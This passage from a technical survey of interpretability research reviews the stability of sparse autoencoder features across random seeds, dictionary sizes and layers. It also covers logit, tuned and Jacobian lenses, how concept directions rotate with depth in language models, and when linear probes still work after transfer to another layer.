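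Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. Their evidence for incompleteness is strong, but their evidence that latents in large SAEs are compounds is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A meta-SAE is also an SAE whose size researchers choose, so there is no special reason to treat the parts it finds as indivisible.

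### How far random seeds agree

Two dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired the latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

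Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained with different seeds on part of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia dictionary, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew or k increased, and rose with longer training. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was about 0.10.

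*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of runs. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

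The unstable 10% of latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Deleting unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents from different runs also spanned much the same subspace. In a plane, for example, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction recurs, but either pair can describe every point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Features spread over the whole space recurred in nearly every run, while features packed into a plane recurred about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this accounts for every unstable latent in a real model. Where it does, the change of coordinates comes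 from the tool, not from a change in the model's representations.

More training doesn't remove the problem. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Too little training makes it much worse, and the usual quality checks can miss this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference.

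A latent can have a plausible label even if it doesn't recur across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, but automatically generated explanations could still score well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites similar work in which random features matched trained SAEs on tests of interpretability. It may be possible to predict which latents will recur without training several SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with six statistics from a single run, and the best predictor is how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is.

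### The case for making consistency a goal

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE latents are a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much of the inconsistency is avoidable, and that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. Their measure pairs latents from two runs and averages the cosine similarity between them, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

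This figure isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it is an average similarity and theirs is a share of latents. A hundred pairs would average 0.80 if 80 were identical and 20 had nothing in common, or if every pair had a cosine of 0.80. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, so their result shows what careful tuning can achieve, not what to expect from a dictionary trained for another purpose.

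Another argument for fixed units uses a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k directions, no two such sums coincide, and the data cover enough combinations. Then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly under these conditions are the same, except for the order and scale of their latents. Real SAEs, however, leave some error, and nobody knows the right k or the true number of features.

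In tests on artificial data, the number of latents affected how closely the learned latents matched the true features and how closely runs matched each other. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the average similarity between learned latents and true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was 0.77, as the spare latents could represent the same features in different ways. Two runs can therefore disagree even when both describe the data well. With 800 true features and 80 latents, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

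Consistency also rises with how often a latent fires. In the Pythia dictionaries, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for safety research, where the important concepts may be rare.

Researchers disagree on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the best and attributed the lower score of standard SAEs partly to latents that seldom fire. Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more stable than TopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues did too. Gerasimov and colleagues classed under 1% of a standard SAE's latents as unstable, compared with about 10% for TopK, but the standard SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately.

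Some researchers object that a decomposition can be useful without being repeatable. Song and colleagues accept this when the decomposition is used for exploration, but not when it is used to support claims about causes or safety, and that distinction seems right. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximation among several.

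### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can disagree even if the model does have a fixed set of units. They assume that the representation of a text x is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where a₁ to a_M are the directions of M "atoms" and at most K of the activities z are above zero for any text. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine the activities.

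The paper proves that if texts combine the atoms richly enough, no other exact dictionary is as efficient as this one. Any exact description needs at least K directions per text, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K at once. The theorem shows that the atoms would be unique if they existed, but not that real models have them.

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result for undersized dictionaries, which they call the recovery principle. A nearly optimal dictionary of size m, trained with the right sparsity on suitably varied data, recovers every atom that satisfies

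pᵢ ≥ C × T(m).

Here pᵢ is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers rarer atoms while keeping the common ones. As an analogy, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful because they make it easier to describe a tree in a field.

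The theory predicts that many latents in small dictionaries will recur in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents, and that large enough dictionaries will contain both general latents and their specific variants. It doesn't predict how many latents will recur, because C is unknown.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, with two embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. The results don't directly cover the residual stream of a chat model, which they suggest testing next. The table gives the share of latents with a match at a cosine of 0.7 or more. The first two columns of results use the original dictionaries, and the last two are controls.

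| Source width | Gemini: in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: in every larger dictionary | Gemini: same test, source retrained with k = 128 | Gemini: in a same-sized dictionary with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

The rows aren't equally demanding, because a latent from the smallest dictionary needs a match in eight larger ones, while a latent from the 32,768-wide dictionary needs a match in only two. The original dictionaries used a k of 32 or 64 at these widths, rising to 128 for the largest. When the source dictionaries also used 128, the Gemini shares fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, so some of the persistence depends on how k changes with dictionary size.

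Nearly half of the latents in the dictionary of size 32,768 had no match in a dictionary of the same size trained with a new seed, so retraining alone could explain most of the failures to persist. For the dictionary of size 512, only 8% of latents had no match after retraining with a new seed, but 41% had no match in the larger dictionaries, which suggests a real effect of size.

In the Gemini model, matching latents by firing pattern gave lower figures than matching them by direction. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, 59.7% had a counterpart in every larger dictionary when matched by firing pattern, compared with 72.6% when matched by direction.

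The other two predictions also held fairly well. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while pairs from principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, shared at most 15%. A general latent that had split could also return in a larger dictionary. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent caught 96% of words starting with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". The corresponding latent caught 24%, 34% and 39% in the dictionary of 2,048, but 95%, 93% and 98% in the largest.

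Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several atoms. A dictionary with room for one latent about pets has a general "pet" latent. With room for two, it has "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the k of the largest ones, so overly tight sparsity may have caused most of the splitting.

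This reinterprets the findings of Leask and colleagues more than it refutes them. If a small dictionary recovers only the most common atoms, it should be incomplete, and if k is too low, the latents of a large dictionary should be compounds. The disagreement is about whether a big enough dictionary with the right sparsity would recover the atoms. Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing size or sparsity would be enough to remove absorption. The new results make that less certain, but they come from a different kind of model, and nobody has an independent way to recognise an atom. Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms.

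### What counts of persistent and new latents can show

A comparison of SAE latents across checkpoints needs a baseline from retraining the SAE on one checkpoint with a different seed but the same size, data and k. If 45% of the latents from one checkpoint have a match at the next, and only 42% match between two SAEs trained on the first checkpoint, the 45% is no evidence that the model changed. Seed variation would not explain most of the unmatched latents if the baseline were 92%.

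Shared starting weights can make features from different SAEs more likely to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so matches between neighbouring layers in that collection may be partly due to the seed.

Finding the same latent in independently trained dictionaries is good evidence that something in the activations has persisted, because latents almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance. But a latent can keep its direction and still start to miss words it should fire on, as "starts with S" did with "short", so researchers should also compare the texts on which it fires.

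A missing latent is weaker evidence about the model. It may have split, another latent may have absorbed part of it, or the new dictionary may describe the same subspace with different directions. Even under the atomic theory, a latent's direction can change while its firing pattern stays fixed. Take a general feature (1, 0) and a specific one (0, 1) that never occurs without it. A dictionary can replace the specific direction with (−2, 1) and raise the general latent's activity to compensate, since 3 × (1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (1, 1). Both latents fire on the same texts as before, but the specific one now has a cosine of 0.45 with its old direction and fails the usual threshold. A researcher has to fit a new probe to the model's activations to find out whether the information is gone.

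The number of "new" latents also depends on the sizes of the dictionaries. If each latent in a dictionary of 768 had its own match in one of 1,536, half of the larger dictionary would still be new, even though both describe the same model. A simple count gives a rare punctuation latent as much weight as one that fires constantly. Weighting latents by how much they contribute to the reconstruction would reduce the influence of the rare, unstable ones, but it could hide a change in a rare concept that a safety monitor relies on.

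## Changes of coordinates from layer to layer

A latent in one dictionary can lack a counterpart in another because the two dictionaries divide up the activations differently, so probes and direct decoders give clearer evidence about what changes with depth. Much of that evidence concerns whether all the layers of a model share one coordinate system.

The argument that representations keep their meaning from layer to layer rests on the shared residual stream. If layer 5 writes "French" along some direction, every later layer can read it there, and moving it to another direction would use up some of the model's capacity.

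The argument against coordinates staying the same across layers is that each layer has its own reading and writing matrices. A concept only has to lie in a direction that the next computation to use it can read. The last layers, for example, have to represent information in a form that suits the unembedding matrix, and that form may not suit an attention head in a middle layer. Training may therefore favour layers that write a concept again in a new direction.

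A change of direction is compatible with both arguments. Suppose the average activation at layer 10 is (1, 0) for harmful prompts and (−1, 0) for benign ones. In one model, later layers add (0, 1.73) to harmful prompts and (0, −1.73) to benign ones. This turns the direction between the two averages by 60 degrees, so its cosine with the old direction is 0.5. But a probe from layer 10 still gives average scores of 1 and −1, and it works as well as before if the scatter along the first axis hasn't grown. In a second model, later layers rotate all the activations by 60 degrees, which gives the same cosine but halves the old probe's average scores.

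In the first model, where everything new is perpendicular to the old direction, the cosine is simply the old distance between the two averages divided by the new distance:

cosine = ‖Dₗ‖ / ‖Dₘ‖,

where D is the difference between the averages, first at layer l and then at a later layer m. A cosine of 0.5 requires the distance to double, and a cosine of 0.02 requires it to grow fiftyfold. A cosine near zero therefore suggests that later layers have cancelled the old direction or buried it under much larger contributions.

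### The logit lens

One way to test for shared coordinates is to decode a middle layer with the unembedding matrix, W_U. The model's real scores for the next token are

scores = W_U · norm(hₗ + uₗ + uₗ₊₁ + … + u_last),

where norm is the final rescaling and the u terms are the updates still to come after layer l. The logit lens sets all those updates to zero:

logit lens = W_U · norm(hₗ).

The logit lens gives sensible results only if the layer it decodes already uses the output's coordinates. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that predictions decoded from successive layers of GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

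The logit lens worked less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed one example in which it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next one.

They also measured the lens's systematic bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and calculating the divergence between the two averages. The bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if it gave every token the model predicts a sixteenth of that token's average probability at the final layer, and gave the rest to tokens the model never predicts. For comparison, the final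 outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

The logit lens can fail to decode information that a layer stores in different coordinates from the final layer, so its failure doesn't show that the layer lacks the information.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, corrects for two possible differences between a middle layer and the last one. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, in which case replacing their updates with zero is a poor guess, so the lens adds a learned constant bₗ. Later layers may also change the axes, so it multiplies by a learned matrix Aₗ:

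tuned lens = W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The tuned lens gives each layer its own matrix Aₗ, which can undo a rotation, a stretch or a shear, and its own constant bₗ, which can undo a translation. Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the lens's predictions match the final layer's as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and it predicted the next token better at every depth in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

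The same study compared the layers of Pythia 12B. For each layer, the researchers computed a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together, and took the cosine between the matrices of different layers. Unlike CKA, this score changes when the axes rotate. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 initially dominated the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which helps explain why its decoder decodes them inaccurately. But a covariance matrix mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so the smooth decline need not hold for any particular concept.

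More recent models show the same contrast between the two lenses. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). From the first layer onwards, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first among roughly 100,000 tokens at about 20% of positions. In the two largest models, the logit lens almost never ranked it first until the final part of the network.

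Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the predictive information is present from the start but misaligned with the output. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the lens is a matrix trained to imitate the output. It can learn that "United" often precedes "States" and apply this to the embedding of "United", whether or not the model has computed a prediction yet. Some of the 20% may therefore come from associations the lens learned in training.

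This problem affects their second measurement less. They extracted from each lens the subspace on which its matrix acts most strongly, and compared it with the subspace from the next layer. The similarity between adjacent layers rose over roughly the first 20% of the network, stayed high for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase, and the first and last phases grew little.

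### The Jacobian lens

A lens trained on final predictions can also miss intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a model does intermediate reasoning without writing it down. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's causal effects instead of what it predicts.

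A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of the final-layer vector would change if someone slightly changed each entry of the vector at layer l. The slopes depend on the text, so the method averages them over a thousand prompts, over all positions t, and over the final-layer vectors at t and every later position t′:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

Jacobian lens = W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ).

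If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again. Otherwise, Jₗ translates from the layer's coordinates to the output's. Each row of W_UJₗ is a direction at layer l that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce a certain token, now or later. Suppose the direction for "harm" is (0, 1) at the output, and the layers in between rotate (1, 0) to (0, 1). The lens's direction for "harm" at layer l is then (1, 0).

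Both the concepts active in a model and where the model stores them can change from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a single token position, the lens's top words included "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of the word that the model was copying. A probe for "nine" would detect it less and less strongly after the middle of this sequence, even if the direction for "nine" never moved, because the model had gone on to the next step of the calculation.

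The study divides the network into three bands. In roughly the first third, the lens's output is noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, it gives coherent concepts that often persist over several tokens. In the last layers, it mainly gives the next token. Several statistics change at about the same depths, including how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens and how often the top-scoring token matches the model's next prediction. The transitions are more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

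Part of the evidence for a stable middle band is the high CKA between the lens directions of different layers. Because CKA ignores rotation, this shows that the directions for "dog", "cat" and other tokens keep similar relations to one another across the band, but not that "dog" keeps the same direction. Lombardo and colleagues' subspaces do change under rotation, and they also change least between neighbouring layers in the middle, though their middle phase runs from about 20% to 79% of the depth. The studies used different models and measures, so the exact boundaries matter less than the pattern.

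Nobody knows whether the early band lacks such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. An experiment that didn't depend on the lens indicates that the model's processing of a word does change near the boundary, though it doesn't settle what the earlier layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

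The lens's directions also affect later computation. Researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport. When they swapped the lens direction for its choice, "soccer", with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Barez and colleagues consider the lens's usefulness for intervention an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which are mainly decoding tools. All three lenses work with single tokens, so the basic method has no direction for a multi-token concept such as "prompt injection".

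A probe may rely on quite different parts of the activation from those the lens captures. Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors from average activations and split each into the part that a few lens directions could rebuild and the remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping concepts along that part put the intended answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A linear probe could detect a concept mostly from the remainder, so the probe's direction might change with depth in ways the lens would not reveal.

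### What an average of slopes can hide

Two later papers question what the averaged Jacobian means. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare it with the best linear predictor of the final-layer vectors, in the sense of smallest squared error. Write h for the activation at layer l and y for the final-layer vector averaged over the current and later positions. The best predictor has the matrix

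W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

They show that Jₗ equals W* if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but generally not otherwise. For example, suppose the rest of the network computes the one-dimensional function x³, and x is always very close to −1 or 1. The slope of x³ at both points is 3, so the average Jacobian is about 3. The outputs are also close to −1 or 1, so the straight line that best predicts them from x has a slope of about 1.

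On Qwen3-8B, the error from non-Gaussian activations and the error from using a linear map were both smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that this explains the noisy early band. If they are right, at least some of the noise comes from the lens. But the mismatch with W* is not always a mistake. In the x³ example, 3 is the correct value for how sensitive the output is to a small change in x, which is what Gurnee and colleagues wanted to measure.

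The averaging over positions also matters. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect, and rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs. With the top 20%, the lens showed the correct intermediate concept in an average of 22.1 places across six tasks, up from 18.7. With the top 1%, the average fell to 16.5. Results on multi-step reasoning did not improve.

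Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, doubt that the Gaussian argument applies to language models, because a few activations in these models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also object that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any actual text. Suppose the later layers rotate a vector by 60 degrees in half of all contexts and by −60 degrees in the other half. The average of the two rotations halves the vector's length and leaves its direction unchanged, which happens in neither context.

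In place of the Gaussian argument, they show which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v).

The first factor is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final layer. The second is how steady that effect is from one later token to the next, and the third is how consistent it is between contexts. The second and third factors range from 0 to 1. In the example with two rotations, the effect has size 1 in each context and the consistency is 0.5, so the product is 0.5.

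Ostrow and colleagues tested this on four open models and found that the lens's leading directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions, though principal component analysis sometimes found directions with effects as large. They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden variables, for which they could calculate the factors in advance. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. For the open models, they used only one layer each and fitted the lens on one dataset.

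Whether a lens works can also depend on its end point. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. A lens aimed at the last state failed on both looped models in the study, but lenses aimed at other states worked and passed intervention tests.

These criticisms weaken the claim that the lens translates everything in a layer into the output's coordinates. They don't affect the intervention results, and they support the narrower claim that the lens finds directions whose effects on the output are large and consistent across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues prove that such directions can account for almost none or almost all of the variation in the activations. A concept whose effect depends heavily on context could therefore be prominent at a layer, and easy for a probe to detect, without showing up in the lens.

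### How far concept directions turn

Researchers can use lenses to track the directions for vocabulary words across layers. For any other concept, they can use the same method to fit a direction at each layer and then compare the results.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares directions related to risk-taking across layers in four open models with 28 to 34 layers. Most of the directions are differences between average activations under contrasting prompts, such as "Maximize risk" and "Minimize risk". Ignoring sign, the cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Eight layers away, it was close to the value for random vectors. This happened in all four models and for every family of methods. Later layers probably cancelled much of the old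 direction, because if they had only added perpendicular contributions, the difference between the two averages would have had to grow enormously in those eight layers.

One of the nine methods gave a much more stable direction, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. It has the model answer questions as a bold, risk-seeking character and as a cautious one, and averages the activations over the answers. Most of the others use the activation at the last token of the prompt. The difference may arise because averaging over many tokens removes whatever is specific to preparing the next word, which probably changes quickly with depth. If so, how quickly the direction rotates depends partly on how researchers extract it.

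*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is a broader survey of the depths where concepts form, covering 17 concepts in 29 base models (493 concept-model pairs). For each layer, Henry computed the difference of means and a separation score, the distance between the two means divided by the typical scatter around them. He then split the network into regions, each containing one peak of that score. A concept had 2.21 regions on average.

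The mean cosine between the start and end of a concept's main region was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Estimation error explains little of this change, since the measured noise floor was a cosine of 0.970. The figures ignore sign, so a complete reversal would count as no change.

Some of this turning is better described as the model forming a concept than as a finished concept changing direction. Where the two sets of sentences are still weakly separated, the difference between their means may mostly reflect incidental differences in vocabulary. This difference changes as the model computes the concept. In that case, a probe fitted at the start of the region would detect something other than the concept it is labelled with, and its failure at the end would be due as much to the wrong label as to a change in how the model encodes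 the concept.

The direction was steadier after the region ended, at least for one more layer. The mean cosine across that step was 0.828 in the 598 cases where the network had a further layer. Adding the other 493 cases, which compare the last layer with itself, raises the mean to 0.906. Henry didn't measure whether the settled direction persists to the output.

He first recommended reading a concept just after its region ends, because the direction has settled there. Directions from that layer beat directions from the peak of separation in 69.2% of pairs. But the August 2026 revision adds a corrected control that matches layer depth, and the figure falls to 53.3%, about chance. He now concludes that the benefit comes from using a later layer, not from the end of the region itself, and withdraws several other claims from the May version. The paper is still the work of a single independent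 researcher, but its basic measurement of rotation is simple and agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' results.

### What stays the same when the directions turn

Relations between concepts can stay the same even when every direction changes, because rotating all the directions together preserves the angles between them. For example, the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. A 90-degree rotation turns them into (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each vector is now perpendicular to its original direction, but the cosine between them is still 0.6.

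Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions that changed models' self-reported appetite for risk were nearly perpendicular to directions that changed how much risk the models took in simple games, at every depth they tested. In a statistical model of the cosines between all pairs of directions at the same layer, the types of method used to find the two directions explained 60% of the variation. Relative depth explained another 4.5%, and the choice of model 0.6%.

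The relations between directions were not completely fixed. Directions from related methods grew more alike over the first half of the network, and then their similarity levelled off. When the researchers averaged each direction over layers before comparing it with another, the result differed about eightfold from the average of the within-layer cosines. They attribute the gap to averaging nearly perpendicular vectors. A rotation shared exactly by both directions would not normally produce so large a gap, so some of the angles between directions may change too, perhaps enough to flip the sign of the cosine, which absolute cosines would hide. Whether or not the angles change, it is safer to compare two concepts within each layer before averaging.

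Stable relations between directions are of limited help to a monitor, because a frozen probe doesn't rotate with the activations. They are more useful for repairing the probe. If many known directions have rotated together, their old and new positions can be used to work out how to rotate the probe.

### Moving a probe to another layer

If the later layer's activations were an invertible linear function of the earlier layer's, h′ = Mh + c, a probe could keep exactly the same scores with

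w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c.

Real layers aren't linear, and within one model it is usually easier to train a new probe on the same labelled texts. Applying the old probe unchanged is still useful because it shows how much of their encoding two layers share.

The clearest results come from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to predict utilities, numbers that summarise how strongly a model prefers different options, and applies the probe from each layer to every other layer. Layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59 formed two families. Any two probe directions from the later family had a cosine of at least 0.5, and those from adjacent layers had a cosine of at least 0.8. A probe from any layer after about 25 predicted utilities well at all the others in that range. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves of the network.

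This preference direction was much more stable than most of the risk directions, so there is no general number of layers over which a probe remains valid. Probes transferred well at cosines as low as 0.5, which also fits the case in which later layers add to a direction without removing it. A shared rotation of 60 degrees would have halved the old probe's signal. Smaller angles may do little harm in either case. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that a frozen probe's AUROC barely changed when the direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but this rotation was between related models, not between layers.

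Belrose and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the tuned lens. They applied the matrix and constant fitted for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured how much worse the predictions became. The penalty was low for nearby layers and rose as the layers' covariance matrices became less similar (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). It was also higher when a lens fitted on layers with the two outlier dimensions was applied to layers without them than in the reverse case. A decoder can depend on a large component that another layer doesn't have.

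None of these results shows that a monitor with a fixed threshold would still work at a different layer. The preference study measured transfer by the correlation between predicted and true utilities. Like AUROC, this correlation doesn't change when all the scores are shifted or rescaled. If activations at the new layer have larger norms, for example, a probe moved there may need a new threshold even if it ranks examples perfectly.

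When a transferred probe fails, a probe refitted at the later layer can show whether the information is still there. If that fails too, the information may have moved to another token position, as the first-letter information in Gemma 2 did. The original label may also have described a property that only early layers carry, such as the presence of alarming words. In that case, a probe trained for the real concept could work better at the later layer than the original probe did at the earlier one.

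Comparing models of different depth by layer number can be misleading. Kocielnik and colleagues note that layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. Matching layers by percentage is better but imperfect, because the first and last phases that Lombardo and colleagues identified take up a nearly fixed number of layers, whatever the model's depth. A layer at a given percentage can therefore be in the last phase of a shallow model but come before that phase in a deep one.

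## Whether individual features persist from layer to layer

Researchers have probed for concepts chosen in advance and found that some keep a usable direction through half a network, while others lose theirs within eight layers. With sparse autoencoders, they can instead study thousands of features at once, testing whether a latent at layer 10 has a counterpart at layer 11 and for how many more layers the matches continue.

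Ordinary SAEs don't supply the links, because each dictionary describes one layer, and latent 500 at layer 10 has no connection to latent 500 at layer 11. There are three ways to make the connection:

- Compare firing patterns: run the same texts through both dictionaries and pair the latents that are active on the same tokens.
- Compare decoder directions: pair the latents whose directions are most alike, which requires no texts.
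- Train one dictionary on several layers, so that each latent has a single identity from the start.

The 2024 studies that established these methods for SAEs reached different conclusions about how much persists, partly because each method has its own definition of "the same feature".

### Latents that fire on the same tokens

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used public SAEs for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents each. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of latents in adjacent layers. They classed a latent as "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95, "disappeared" if no latent in the next layer met that threshold, and "appeared" if no latent in the previous layer did.

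More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. The exact shares depend on the 0.95 threshold, which an experimenter chose by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing.

A latent that responds to the word "panic" does persist, forming a chain from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, described the latents in this chain variously as panic and anxiety, fear or distress, and a sense of urgency or crisis. Someone who compared only the labels might have thought the meaning was drifting.

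Other latents had more complicated successors. A layer-2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 latents did, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for certain place names, especially Estonia. A layer-2 latent for "evidence" in courts, economics and science had a successor at layer 4 that responded only to evidence in court.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the latents that disappeared were still in the residual stream but missing from the next layer's dictionary. They looked for each old latent's direction in the part of the next layer's activation that that layer's SAE failed to rebuild. They found no sign of it and suggest that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. The check can't establish that the information is gone, because it would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction or one that the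 next dictionary rebuilt from several other latents.

### Latents that point the same way

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which treats the problem as one of reordering. Suppose the latents of two layers have decoder directions a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …. SAE Match looks for the permutation π, a one-to-one pairing, that minimises

‖a₁ − b_π(1)‖² + ‖a₂ − b_π(2)‖² + ….

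Reordering doesn't change the lengths of the directions, so this is the same as maximising the sum of dot products between partners. The published version also compares encoder weights and biases, but comparing decoder directions alone worked about as well.

Pairing latents one-to-one across layers can keep a latent from being matched with the one most similar to it. Suppose one layer has latents a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the next has b₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and b₂ = (0, 1). Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁, with cosines of 0.96 and 0.94. But the total cosine similarity is larger when a₁ is paired with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ (0.96 + 0.6 = 1.56), so a₂ is matched with b₂ despite being much more similar to b₁.

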